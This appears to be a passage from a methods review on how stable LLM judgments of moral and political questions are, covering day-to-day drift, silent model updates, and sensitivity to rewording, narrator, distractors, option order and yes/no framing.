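Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, repeated the same questions for 30 days from 13 September 2026 with much newer chatbots: Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents, from Obama to Trump's second term, on a scale of −5 to +5, and 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale of 1 to 5. Value questionnaires don't ask for judgments about consequences, but these judgments show how steady a chatbot's opinions on contested subjects are.

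Vasilyev gave each chatbot the same prompt twice in a row every day, using the ordinary consumer apps and a new temporary chat for each run. The order of the items changed from day to day but was the same for both runs on a given day. The table gives the average difference between two scores for the same presidential action.

| Answers compared | Claude and Gemini | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 points | 0.55 points |
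| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 points | about 1.0 point |

Much of the increase appeared after one day, when the gaps grew by 0.08 to 0.20 points. The events were months or years old, so one more day of news is unlikely to explain this, and Vasilyev attributes it mainly to the new order of the items. For Claude and Gemini, the next 24 days added another 0.06 to 0.14 points. Switching to a different company's chatbot made a bigger difference than waiting 25 days, except in Mistral's case.

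Few same-day changes were reversals. The Claude models gave the same action opposite signs in less than 1% of same-day pairs, Mistral in 2.3% and Gemini in almost 4%.

The monthly averages hide several sudden changes in the services. Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its app on 27 September. The chatbot's average confidence in its scores for the actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and the scores became milder. Its two runs on the same day also agreed more closely than before, so the update changed the test-retest reliability as well as the answers.

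Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September, then returned to normal. At high effort, the average distance of its scores from zero fell from 2.8 to 2.0 on those days. At maximum effort, it scored 14.3% of the actions exactly zero, compared with 2.5% on the other days before 22 September. The cause is unknown. Vasilyev picked out the five days after seeing the data, which may exaggerate the contrast, but the scores before and after 22 September also differed in a simple comparison.

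A researcher who tested Opus 5 on 18 September and again on 25 September would have seen its judgments become more extreme, but one who started a day earlier would have seen little change. Repeating the prompt a hundred times on 18 September wouldn't have revealed the problem, because all the answers would have come from the same unusual day.

When asked each day for its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August. On those six days it also wrote longer comments and rated the reforms' effects as smaller, while its scores for the presidential actions barely changed. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name.

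Longer studies have also found both slow and sudden changes. Vasilyev cites a study by Cen and colleagues, who queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season and found gradual drift and abrupt shifts, some of them unexplained. Nogueira and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions every week for 36 weeks and found a small shift to the right, which often coincided with new releases.

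### A fixed model version in June and August

Researchers can avoid some of these surprises by requesting a specific version of a model through a company's programming interface (API). Huang (2026) did this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a study of how question format affects answers to 20 moral dilemmas. (This is a different Huang from the lead author of the fortnightly GPT-3.5 tests.) The study included some identical prompts sent days or weeks apart, always at temperature 1 and with reasoning off.

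| Model | Time between answers | Pairs of readable answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | four weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's lower agreement looks like sampling noise. Pairs of answers given about two weeks apart agreed 85.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a small set given about three days apart, so there is no sign that disagreement grew with the gap. The model's average position on the dilemmas also moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. The agreement figures exclude the roughly one-fifth to one-quarter of repeated prompts that lacked two readable answers.

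Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less stable. Huang gave it matching sets of prompts in June and August 2026, using the same software and a model name that Anthropic's documentation describes as a fixed version. With reasoning off, the measured effect of option order on its answers shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, where 0 means no effect. The measured effect of asking about approving or opposing an action was −0.273 both times.

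The first result comes from only 11 groups of matched prompts, so its exact size is uncertain, although two larger comparisons found drops of 41% to 48%. The exact match on the second measure is probably partly luck. Both measure bias in how the model responds to a question's format, and don't show that its values changed. But a score that depends on the order of the options could have changed between June and August just because this bias did.

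### ChatGPT-5 after two months

The largest reported change in behaviour under an unchanged name is in how ChatGPT responds in long conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. Graders then counted and rated helpful responses, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and harmful ones, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.

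The researchers compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with August results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, for the same 14 scenarios and API name. GPT-5 graded both sets. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but helpful behaviour was clearly ahead by October. Human graders also found helpful behaviour ahead in October, by a factor of about 2.6, but they hadn't graded the August conversations.

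The older ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same in August and October. If the simulated user or the grading had changed, those results should probably have changed too, so a change in ChatGPT-5 is the most likely explanation. OpenAI may have replaced the model, since it describes the API name as pointing to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. The change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one fixed set of weights behaved differently.

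### How unchanged weights can give different answers

Anthropic promises not to change the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) or configuration behind an existing version name, but warns in its documentation that the surrounding software can change. That software includes the router that directs requests, the safety filters and the program that picks tokens. According to Huang, Anthropic describes the effects as "minor differences". However, in August Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer two veterinary dilemmas that it had answered in June.

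A model's rule for when to reason can also change between tests. At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before answering in 59% of the June trials and in none of the August ones. Huang had to request maximum effort to get it to reason again, and it then reasoned in every trial. Neither setting reproduced the June conditions, so a retest at low effort would have compared answers that often followed reasoning with answers given without it.

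Providers also add instructions that users don't see, such as a system prompt that tells a chatbot how to behave. They can edit these instructions without changing the model. Command-line tools for programmers add a lot of text. By default, Claude's tool added a 17,766-character prompt about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools to Huang's dilemmas. Even at its minimum settings, it added about 500 characters. Some of the added text included the date, so requests with the same question differed slightly if they were sent on different days.

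The same model can therefore behave differently in an app and through an API. Kirgis and colleagues scored harmful behaviour in ChatGPT-4o at 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in the chat app, even though OpenAI presents that API version as a way to test the app's model. Besides hidden instructions, they list possible causes such as different safety filters, extra training, access to tools, or storing the weights at lower precision to save money. OpenAI has also said it may send sensitive conversations to another model, and it is unclear whether that happens through the API.

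### What to record for a retest

Two sets of answers count as a test and retest only if a researcher can show that the prompt, model and settings stayed the same. This requires a record of the complete text sent to the model, including any system prompt, and the exact model name, with a note on whether the provider can redirect that name to a newer version. The researcher should also record the temperature, the time of every request, and whether the requests went through an app, an API or a command-line tool. For models that reason, the record should include the requested effort and the amount of reasoning the model produced. Researchers running a downloaded model should add the chips, software versions and number format.

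Keeping the full replies also helps, because a change in formatting can look like a change of opinion. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to put a yes or no in square brackets, its replies matched the requested format 99.5% of the time in March 2023 and 0.5% of the time in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalized the answer. A program that accepted only lower-case answers would have treated almost all of the June replies as missing.

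Much of this information is unavailable in many consumer apps. Researchers can partly make up for that by spreading each measurement over several days, with at least two runs a day. Differences between runs on the same day show the sampling noise, while differences between days can reveal temporary changes like the one in Opus 5. Huang recommends repeating some of the earlier prompts before combining data from different dates, and reporting how far the answers have moved. Researchers can also test a downloaded model alongside the commercial one. If both scores shift by the same amount, the likely cause is the researchers' own prompts or scoring program.

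## Rewording the question or retelling the dilemma

Using an identical prompt makes two measurements comparable, but any prompt is only one of many ways to word a question. Comparing the answers to two wordings measures parallel-forms reliability only if both have the same meaning.

### When two versions ask the same question

Two versions are equivalent if a careful respondent would have no good reason to answer them differently. This is easiest to judge for a surface edit, which alters a detail that shouldn't matter. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made such edits to Reddit posts. In one post they added a remark that the day was unusually warm, and in another they deleted a sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight. Each edit changed the verdicts of at least three of their four models. The weather is no reason to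 change a verdict, but the second post was about body image, so the deleted sentence may well have mattered.

Paraphrasing an item can change the strength of its claim. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, had GPT-4 write paraphrases and then read all the English ones themselves. Of 657 on controversial topics, they removed three because the meaning had shifted. In one pair, one question was whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the other was whether offering one is the government's responsibility. Someone could support the policy without thinking the government has a duty to adopt it.

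Researchers can also paraphrase the instructions without changing the items. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, compared three prompts that they considered equivalent. One puts "I" in front of each item and asks how accurately the statement describes the model. Another gives the bare item and asks for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). With an item like "Trust others", a model could easily read the second prompt as asking whether it agrees with a piece of advice.

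Translation can introduce mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that Google Translate had translated the answer "a little agree" into a Korean phrase meaning "hardly agree". Even an accurate translation may carry different associations, and the right answer to a question about manners or family duty may depend on local custom.

Changing the narrator alters the story the most. In one of the Reddit posts, "he gave me his old gaming chair" becomes "their partner gave the main person an old gaming chair" in the third-person version. The reader can no longer tell that the partner is a man, and the narrator no longer has a stake in what happened.

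### Why the early studies disagreed

Gupta and colleagues gave ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 a personality test with 300 items, 60 for each of the Big Five traits. They took their prompts from three earlier research groups and adjusted them to use five-point scales. These are ChatGPT's average scores:

| Trait | Lettered options | Numbered options | Bare scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
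| Openness | 4.48 | 3.32 | 2.57 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 | 3.30 | 2.53 |
| Extraversion | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.47 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 | 3.08 | 2.68 |
| Neuroticism | 4.27 | 3.20 | 2.52 |

The team ran 30 significance tests on ChatGPT's scores, half comparing different prompts and half comparing opposite option orders. The scores differed significantly in 29 of them. The differences between prompts were large, up to 2.1 points.

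Within each column, however, the five traits get similar scores. ChatGPT appears both highly conscientious and highly neurotic under the first prompt, and neither under the third. Each prompt seems to lead ChatGPT to choose from a different part of the scale, whatever the item, rather than to express a different personality.

Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the Big Five Inventory. They combined five sets of instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of answer label and two option orders to make 2,500 forms. The instructions included versions of all three of Gupta's prompts. For each feature, such as one set of instructions, they compared GPT-3.5's average score on the forms that had it with its average on the rest. The averages differed by more than 0.15 points in only 7 of 135 comparisons, and the researchers judged the test satisfactorily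 reliable.

Huang and colleagues suggested that their results conflicted with Gupta's because Gupta's team took the most common of five or ten answers, while Huang's team used averages. But Gupta's paper mentions that procedure only as an alternative. Its published scores come from answers generated at a temperature of 0.01, and Huang's team generated theirs at 0.

A better explanation is that Gupta's team compared individual forms, while Huang's team compared averages over hundreds of them. If a set of instructions raises scores with lettered options and lowers them with numbered ones, the effects cancel out in the average. Huang's data contain some evidence of such combinations. GPT-3.5's scores on 77 forms were far from the rest, and nearly all of those forms combined numbered options, a descending scale, and either Arabic or Chinese. Huang's prompts also contained 17 to 27 items each,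 which may have helped GPT-3.5 tell the traits apart, while Gupta's templates had room for only one.

Anyone tracking a model uses one form or a few, so the spread between forms matters more than the averages. Across the 2,500 forms, GPT-3.5's trait scores had standard deviations of about 0.4 points, so scores from two randomly chosen forms would typically differ by √2 × 0.4, or about 0.6 points. GPT-4 Turbo's standard deviations were 0.72 to 0.87, about as large as the differences between people, and its scores on two forms would typically differ by more than a point. All the models in the study have since been replaced, but an average can hide the same variation between forms in newer models.

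Rewording the items mattered more than rewording the instructions, accounting for five of the seven larger differences. On extraversion, one wording produced scores 0.26 points above the average of the other four, and another produced scores 0.29 points below the average of the other four. Each wording makes up a fifth of the forms, so its distance from the overall average is four-fifths of the published difference. The two wordings therefore differ by 0.8 × (0.26 + 0.29), or 0.44 points, even though the researchers had checked that the paraphrases kept their meaning.

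Moore and colleagues had more encouraging results on questions about values. They gave GPT-4o and a range of downloadable models over 8,000 questions, counting paraphrases and translations, on more than 300 topics. Most questions had two possible stances, support or opposition. For each question, they measured how much the model's probabilities for these stances varied between wordings, on a scale where 0 means no variation and a complete reversal scores about 0.46. The large models were at least as consistent across paraphrases as the 81 people who answered the same questions. Having only two stances removes much of the variation that a rating scale would pick up, such as a shift from "agree" to "strongly agree".

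The models were less consistent on controversial topics. Llama 3's answers hardly varied on women's rights, but its inconsistency score on euthanasia was about 0.4, close to the maximum. Both results compare answers to related questions on a topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. A person could reasonably answer yes to one and no to the other, and people's answers on euthanasia also varied a lot.

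Fine-tuned models were mostly less consistent than their base models. Fine-tuning may therefore change how sensitive a model is to wording, as well as which answers it tends to give.

The evidence on translation is harder to interpret. In Huang's data, changing the language shifted GPT-3.5's average by at most 0.14 points. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, found much larger differences when they tested 13 downloadable models on moral scenarios in six languages. They scored the models' agreement with human verdicts from 0 to 1. To rule out translation errors, they included scenarios that native speakers had written and judged in each language. On these, agreement was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi.

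But the native scenarios differed between languages, so these scores can't show whether a model would change its verdict on the same story. A low score in Hindi could mean that the models understand Hindi poorly, or that their verdicts differ from those of Hindi speakers. Either way, a reference set should stay in one language.

### Retelling quarrels from Reddit

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole" from the first three months of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, and six added a remark meant to sway the verdict, such as a claim that the narrator's friends all agree with them. The other two removed the forum's language and retold the story in the first or third person.

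Four models that have since been replaced by newer ones (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) then judged every version at a temperature of 0.4. They could give any of the forum's four verdicts on who was at fault, or ask for more information. Each model judged the original post three times, and its most common verdict was the baseline. A verdict on a rewritten post counted as a flip if it differed from this baseline.

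| Model | Flips after a surface edit | Flips after a persuasive remark | Flips after a change of viewpoint | Originals without three identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

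Some of these flips would have happened without any change to the text, as with GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion polls. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treated the last column as a noise floor. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and the models gave different verdicts on the same text for 4% to 13% of posts, so they concluded that the effect of surface edits was largely noise.

That conclusion is too generous, because the last column counts how often three answers don't all match, while a flip is one new answer that differs from the usual verdict. If a model chooses between two verdicts and gives the less likely one with probability *q*, the chance that three answers don't all match is 3*q*(1 − *q*), and the chance of a flip is about *q*. When *q* is 5%, these are 14% and about 5%. When *q* is 50%, they are 75% and 50%.

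The retest rate comparable with a flip rate should therefore be between a third and two-thirds of the figure in the last column. For all four models together, that is about 3% to 6%, which is below the flip rate of 7.5%. Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own on every model except DeepSeek V3, for which the range is too wide to tell. GPT-4.1's flip rate is above its noise floor even without this correction.

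Changing the viewpoint has an effect well above the noise, however the results are interpreted. In almost 38% of the dilemmas, the answer was stable under surface edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed. A researcher who tested a set only with surface edits could easily conclude that it was robust.

### Why the close cases flip

Suppose a rewording halves the odds that a model will side with the narrator. In a close case, where the model originally sided with the narrator 60% of the time, it now does so 43% of the time, and its usual verdict changes. The same halving lowers 95% to 90% and 99% to 98%, which leaves the usual verdict unchanged.

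In the Reddit data too, verdicts flipped more often after a rewrite when the model's verdicts on the original post varied more between runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original posts 15 times each. They calculated each post's normalized entropy from 14 of the runs and used the other as the baseline for counting flips, so that one unusual verdict would not inflate both figures. The correlation between entropy and flipping ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Depending on the model, the predicted flip rate rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4.

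Verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped least often, at a rate of 8.9%. Verdicts that blamed no one flipped most often, though the paper gives their rate as 30% in one place and 54% in another. For example, three of the four models blamed no one when a man wrote that he had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When the rewritten post replaced his closing question with the statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three models blamed him.

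The number of flips also depends on the scoring rule. In 42% of all flips, and 72% of GPT-4.1's, the verdict changed but the judgment of whether the narrator was at fault did not. For example, the verdict might have changed from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone. A rule that recorded only whether the narrator was at fault would not count these flips.

Repeating each item several times before adopting a reference set would show which items split the model's answers almost evenly. Dropping those items would make the set more stable under rewording but less sensitive to small changes in the model, which would show up first on those items.

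### Whether a new narrator adds information

A flipped verdict may be correct rather than an error, because changing the narrator can change the evidence. People who describe their own quarrels leave things out, so a careful reader has more reason to believe that the roommate shouted first when a neutral narrator reports it than when the other roommate does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept part of this argument, noting that a retelling can subtly change how intentional an act seems, for example.

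The objection can't explain most of the effect, though, because only the third-person retelling changes the narrator. The original posts were in the first person, and the first-person retelling mainly removes references to Reddit and asks "Am I at fault?" instead of using the forum's phrase. It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version.

Both retellings also came with a new evaluation prompt. For the originals, the prompt included the name of the forum, "Am I the Asshole", and the models chose from the forum's own labels. For the retellings, the models analysed an "ethical dilemma" and chose from labels such as "At_Fault". The 24.3% therefore combines the effects of a new text, a new question and new labels. Isolating the narrator's effect would require comparing the first-person and third-person versions using the same question and labels.

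The direction of the changes doesn't support the objection either. Changing the viewpoint turned a verdict against the narrator 1,852 times and in the narrator's favour 1,254 times. If the models had been sceptical of one-sided stories, a neutral retelling should have cleared more narrators, because it gives their version of events more authority. The result would fit a tendency to side with whoever is asking, but the new labels could also have caused it.

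Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 rewritten posts of all kinds and agreed that every one kept the core conflict. But one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, and they mostly picked different posts. A stronger test would have one group of people judge the originals and another judge the retellings. If people's verdicts changed as often as the models' did, the retellings would probably contain different information from the originals.

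For detecting drift, it matters little who is right, because the narrator has to stay the same between readings either way.

### The same story with a different answering procedure

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the story the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. Their standard prompt asks for a verdict and then an explanation. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation first flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt flipped 22.5%. Moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's, although GPT-4.1 was the more consistent of the two when the prompt stayed the same.

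On a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, any two of these three procedures agreed on average 67.6% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, because two procedures that assigned verdicts at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The published kappa of 0.55 implies a chance agreement of about 28% and means that the procedures achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

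Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the procedure matters more than any change to the story, but their samples don't allow that comparison. They tested procedure on a smaller sample, with equal numbers of posts from four types of verdict, based on GPT-4.1's answers. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, and those are the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a much larger share of fragile cases, which raises its flip rates. Some of the flips must also be ordinary retest noise, which is higher for fragile cases.

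In a fourth procedure, the models received only the story, with no instructions, and GPT-4.1 mini sorted their free-form replies into the five verdicts. More than half of these verdicts differed from the standard ones. Part of the difference is sorting error, because GPT-4.1 mini matched two human raters on only 48% and 56% of replies. The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and this result is more trustworthy because GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the raters much better on whether the narrator was at fault. The models mostly offered support and practical advice, which suggests that the standard prompt elicits harsh judgments that someone asking for advice would rarely see.

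Letting the models reason first made their verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured procedures for 69.2% of posts with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. For DeepSeek's models, the figure was 61.3% for R1, a reasoning model, and 58.6% for V3.

### Unrelated stories before the question

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, kept the question fixed and put an unrelated short story or image before it. They chose 30 stories and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one might describe a foul smell. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with three to four billion weights on MoralChoice, on short questions about everyday behaviour, and on Reddit posts.

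Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the action that follows a moral rule, and made them judge other people's behaviour more harshly. The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B, whose average probability of choosing the rule-following action in MoralChoice's easy scenarios fell by more than 30 percentage points.

Neutral and pleasant stories also lowered Llama's score, so most of that drop was not due to unpleasantness. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one lowered the probability by at most just over 10 points in any model. GPT-4.1 was much steadier, with no statistically significant effects on the everyday questions or the Reddit posts. Images had similar but much weaker effects on the two small models that received them.

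Length may explain part of the pattern. The distractor stories averaged 941 characters, far longer than the everyday questions, which averaged 57. The Reddit posts averaged 2,158 characters, and the effects on them were less consistent.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made two of the small models more sensitive to that context. Reasoning reduced the effect in the easy scenarios but didn't remove it. This may be because the models use the context to infer things about the user. In one reasoning text, after a story about an untidy roommate, Qwen3 4B wrote that the user might be in a bad mood and predicted what such a person would be likely to do.

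A bad mood is relevant to predicting behaviour. Shaw and colleagues removed stories about events like a death in the family because those might excuse a person from ordinary duties, but they acknowledge that deciding what is morally irrelevant takes judgment. The MoralChoice scenarios and the stories placed before them both address the reader as "you", so a model could take the story as a description of the person making the choice.

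## Option order, answer labels and yes-or-no form

A model's verdict on a dilemma can change with the answer format, even when the dilemma's wording stays the same. A yes-or-no format can have this effect. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral questions, so their advice changed when the question was reworded to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no".

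404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model biased toward "no" gives that answer both when asked whether to leave the call and help, and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between the two versions of the question averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since replaced.

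The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. This bias is easy to confuse with the bias towards "no", because answering "no" to "Should I pull the lever?" also means choosing to do nothing. After comparing models with and without fine-tuning, Cheung and colleagues concluded that both biases probably come from training the models to be chatbots. More of this training could therefore change how often a model says "no", and so change any score from a single yes-or-no form.

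### What one answer combines

Suppose a prompt ends with "Do you approve of pulling the lever? Answer yes or no." A reply of "yes" could reflect approval of the action, a bias toward the word "yes", or a bias toward the option listed first.

Asking a yes-or-no question many times doesn't separate a model's moral judgment from a tendency to say "yes". *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 answers from each of two older models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, on whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o said "yes" 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. On whether to push a man off a footbridge to save others, GPT-4o said "yes" 0% of the time and o1-mini 40.1%. With so many answers, sampling noise can't explain the differences. But "yes" meant sacrificing one person in both dilemmas, so o1-mini could have been more willing to make the sacrifice or just more inclined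 to say "yes".

Reversing a question once can reveal an inconsistency but can't identify its cause. If "approve" is changed to "oppose", a model that favours the action has to switch from "yes" to "no", and therefore from the first option to the second. A model that doesn't switch may be biased towards a particular word, a position in the list, or agreeing with whatever is proposed.

### Separating the stance from the bias

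Huang designed a set of matched questions to separate these causes. The full study put its 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most models ran at several reasoning settings, which made 23 configurations, and the study used 1.35 million calls. In each dilemma, one action harms someone or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. The main results exclude the two veterinary dilemmas, which some models refused to answer.

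After each story, the prompt asked whether the model approved of the action taken for the greater good, or whether it opposed that action. The two prompts differed only in that verb. Let *p*₊ be the share of answers that endorse the action when "yes" endorses it, and *p*₋ the share when "no" endorses it. Both can be put on a scale from −1 (never endorses) to +1 (always endorses) by doubling them and subtracting 1. If the model's stance on this scale is *z*, and the word "yes" adds a pull *b*, then

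2*p*₊ − 1 = *z* + *b*

2*p*₋ − 1 = *z* − *b*

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives the stance, and subtracting them and halving gives the bias:

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

A hypothetical model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. Its stance is 0.30 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.20, and its bias is 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60. A researcher would report 30% support for the action after asking only the first question and 90% after asking only the second. The stance of 0.20 corresponds to 60% support, halfway between them, and the negative bias indicates a strong tendency to answer "no".

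Adding the "yes" rates for the two questions is also a quick check of consistency. Approving and opposing are opposites, so a consistent model's rates should total 100%. The invented model's rates, 30% and 10%, total only 40%.

### Separating the word from its position

The bias *b* still combines the word "yes" with its place in the list. To separate them, Huang also ran every question with "no" printed before "yes". A pull towards the first option favours "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, while a pull towards the word "yes" works the same way in both. If *d*₁ is the bias with "yes" first and *d*₂ is the bias with "no" first, then

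word effect = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

position effect = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2

If the invented model's bias of −0.60 shrinks to −0.20 when "no" comes first, the word effect is −0.40 and the position effect is −0.20. The model is then biased toward the word "no" and, less strongly, toward whichever option comes last.

The table shows three real models with reasoning off. The last column is the word effect minus the position effect.

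| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word effect | Position effect | Bias with "no" first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.02 |

A bias of −0.91 means Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over the two questions. The exact figure is uncertain because about a fifth of its replies contained no readable answer. Only 43% of the planned sets of four matched answers were complete.

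Haiku 4.5 has two large biases, one towards "no" and one towards the last option. When "no" is printed first, they almost cancel out, so a researcher who used only that order would find hardly any bias.

Saying "no" to both questions isn't always a contradiction, since someone without a firm view might neither approve nor oppose. Huang gives several reasons to doubt that indecision explains the results. When the models answered in their own words, they nearly always chose one of the two actions. Sonnet 4.5 largely stopped favouring "no" when letters or numbers stood for the two answers, although the questions still used "approve" and "oppose". GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet it hardly favoured "no".

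### A pull towards the affirmative verdict

In a yes-or-no question, "yes" always affirms what the question proposes, so a preference for the word looks the same as a preference for affirming. Huang separated the two by asking for "A" or "B" and explaining in the prompt which letter meant yes. The questions used two verbs, two meanings for each letter and two printed orders, which made eight forms. A consistent model should affirm half the time on average across all eight, even if it favours one letter or position.

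GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off scored +0.42, meaning it affirmed about 71% of the time. This was the largest bias toward affirming in the study, although the model had looked almost unbiased in the yes-or-no test. Huang repeated the test with numbers, symbols and other labels at three levels of reasoning, and found the bias in all 15 combinations, with scores from +0.16 to +0.42.

Luna may have had a separate bias towards the word "no" that cancelled its bias towards affirming in the ordinary yes-or-no test. Or having to translate an answer into a label may have created the bias towards affirming. In either case, asking only "Do you approve?" with letters would overstate Luna's support, even if the researcher balanced the letters and their order. Asking "Do you oppose?" as well would reveal the bias.

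The size of the pull towards affirming also depends on how the question is reversed. In a follow-up, Huang replaced the approve-or-oppose pair with two separate questions, one about each action. Luna's pull fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was too small to distinguish from zero, while its word effect in the yes-or-no test went from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's word effect went from −0.70 to −0.85. A correction calculated for one form of question therefore can't safely be applied to another.

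### Letters, numbers and reversed scales

Labels can affect a model's answers even when they seem arbitrary. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 had a preference of 0.32 for "B" when the labels were "A" and "B", but its preference for either label was close to zero when they were "1" and "2". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments. They concluded that the way earlier studies presented the options had biased those studies' results.

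Position effects also vary between models and formats. In Huang's yes-or-no questions, the two Gemini models tended to choose the first option, while the Claude models with sizeable position effects tended to choose the last. Changing the answer labels could reverse the direction of the effect within the same model.

In an early study, *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed reversing the options as a basic test. They argued that a personality questionnaire can't be reliable unless the answers stay the same when the options change order. They tested models that predate modern chatbots, including GPT-NeoX-20B, which chose "very accurate" for 98.9% of statements when that option came first.

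One model's openness score was 3.38 out of 5 with the original option order and 2.62 with the reverse. The two scores add up to 6, as they would if the model kept choosing the same letter, because reversing the options turns every 5 into a 1 and every 4 into a 2. However, consistent ratings across both orders aren't enough to show that a model is responding to the statements, since Song and colleagues found that a model with consistent ratings gave the same one whatever the statement said.

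Larger models later became much more consistent when two options swapped places. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas between pairs of values, such as truth and loyalty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action in 96.1% of them after the swap.

The researchers also asked whether the first action was better than the second, again in both orders. Claude chose consistently across all four versions in only 82.7% of dilemmas. Some drop is inevitable with more versions, but if swapping the order had again changed only 3.9% of the answers, and the new question had changed none, Claude would have been consistent in at least 92% of dilemmas. The comparison question must therefore have caused much of the inconsistency.

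Reversing the options on a rating scale can shift a model's average as well as its individual answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions with four-point scales. They asked each question with the scale in both directions, so 1 might mean "very important" in one version and "not at all important" in the other. They also compared replies that gave only a number with replies that gave the text of the option. They ran each question three times at temperature 0, which should have kept sampling noise low.

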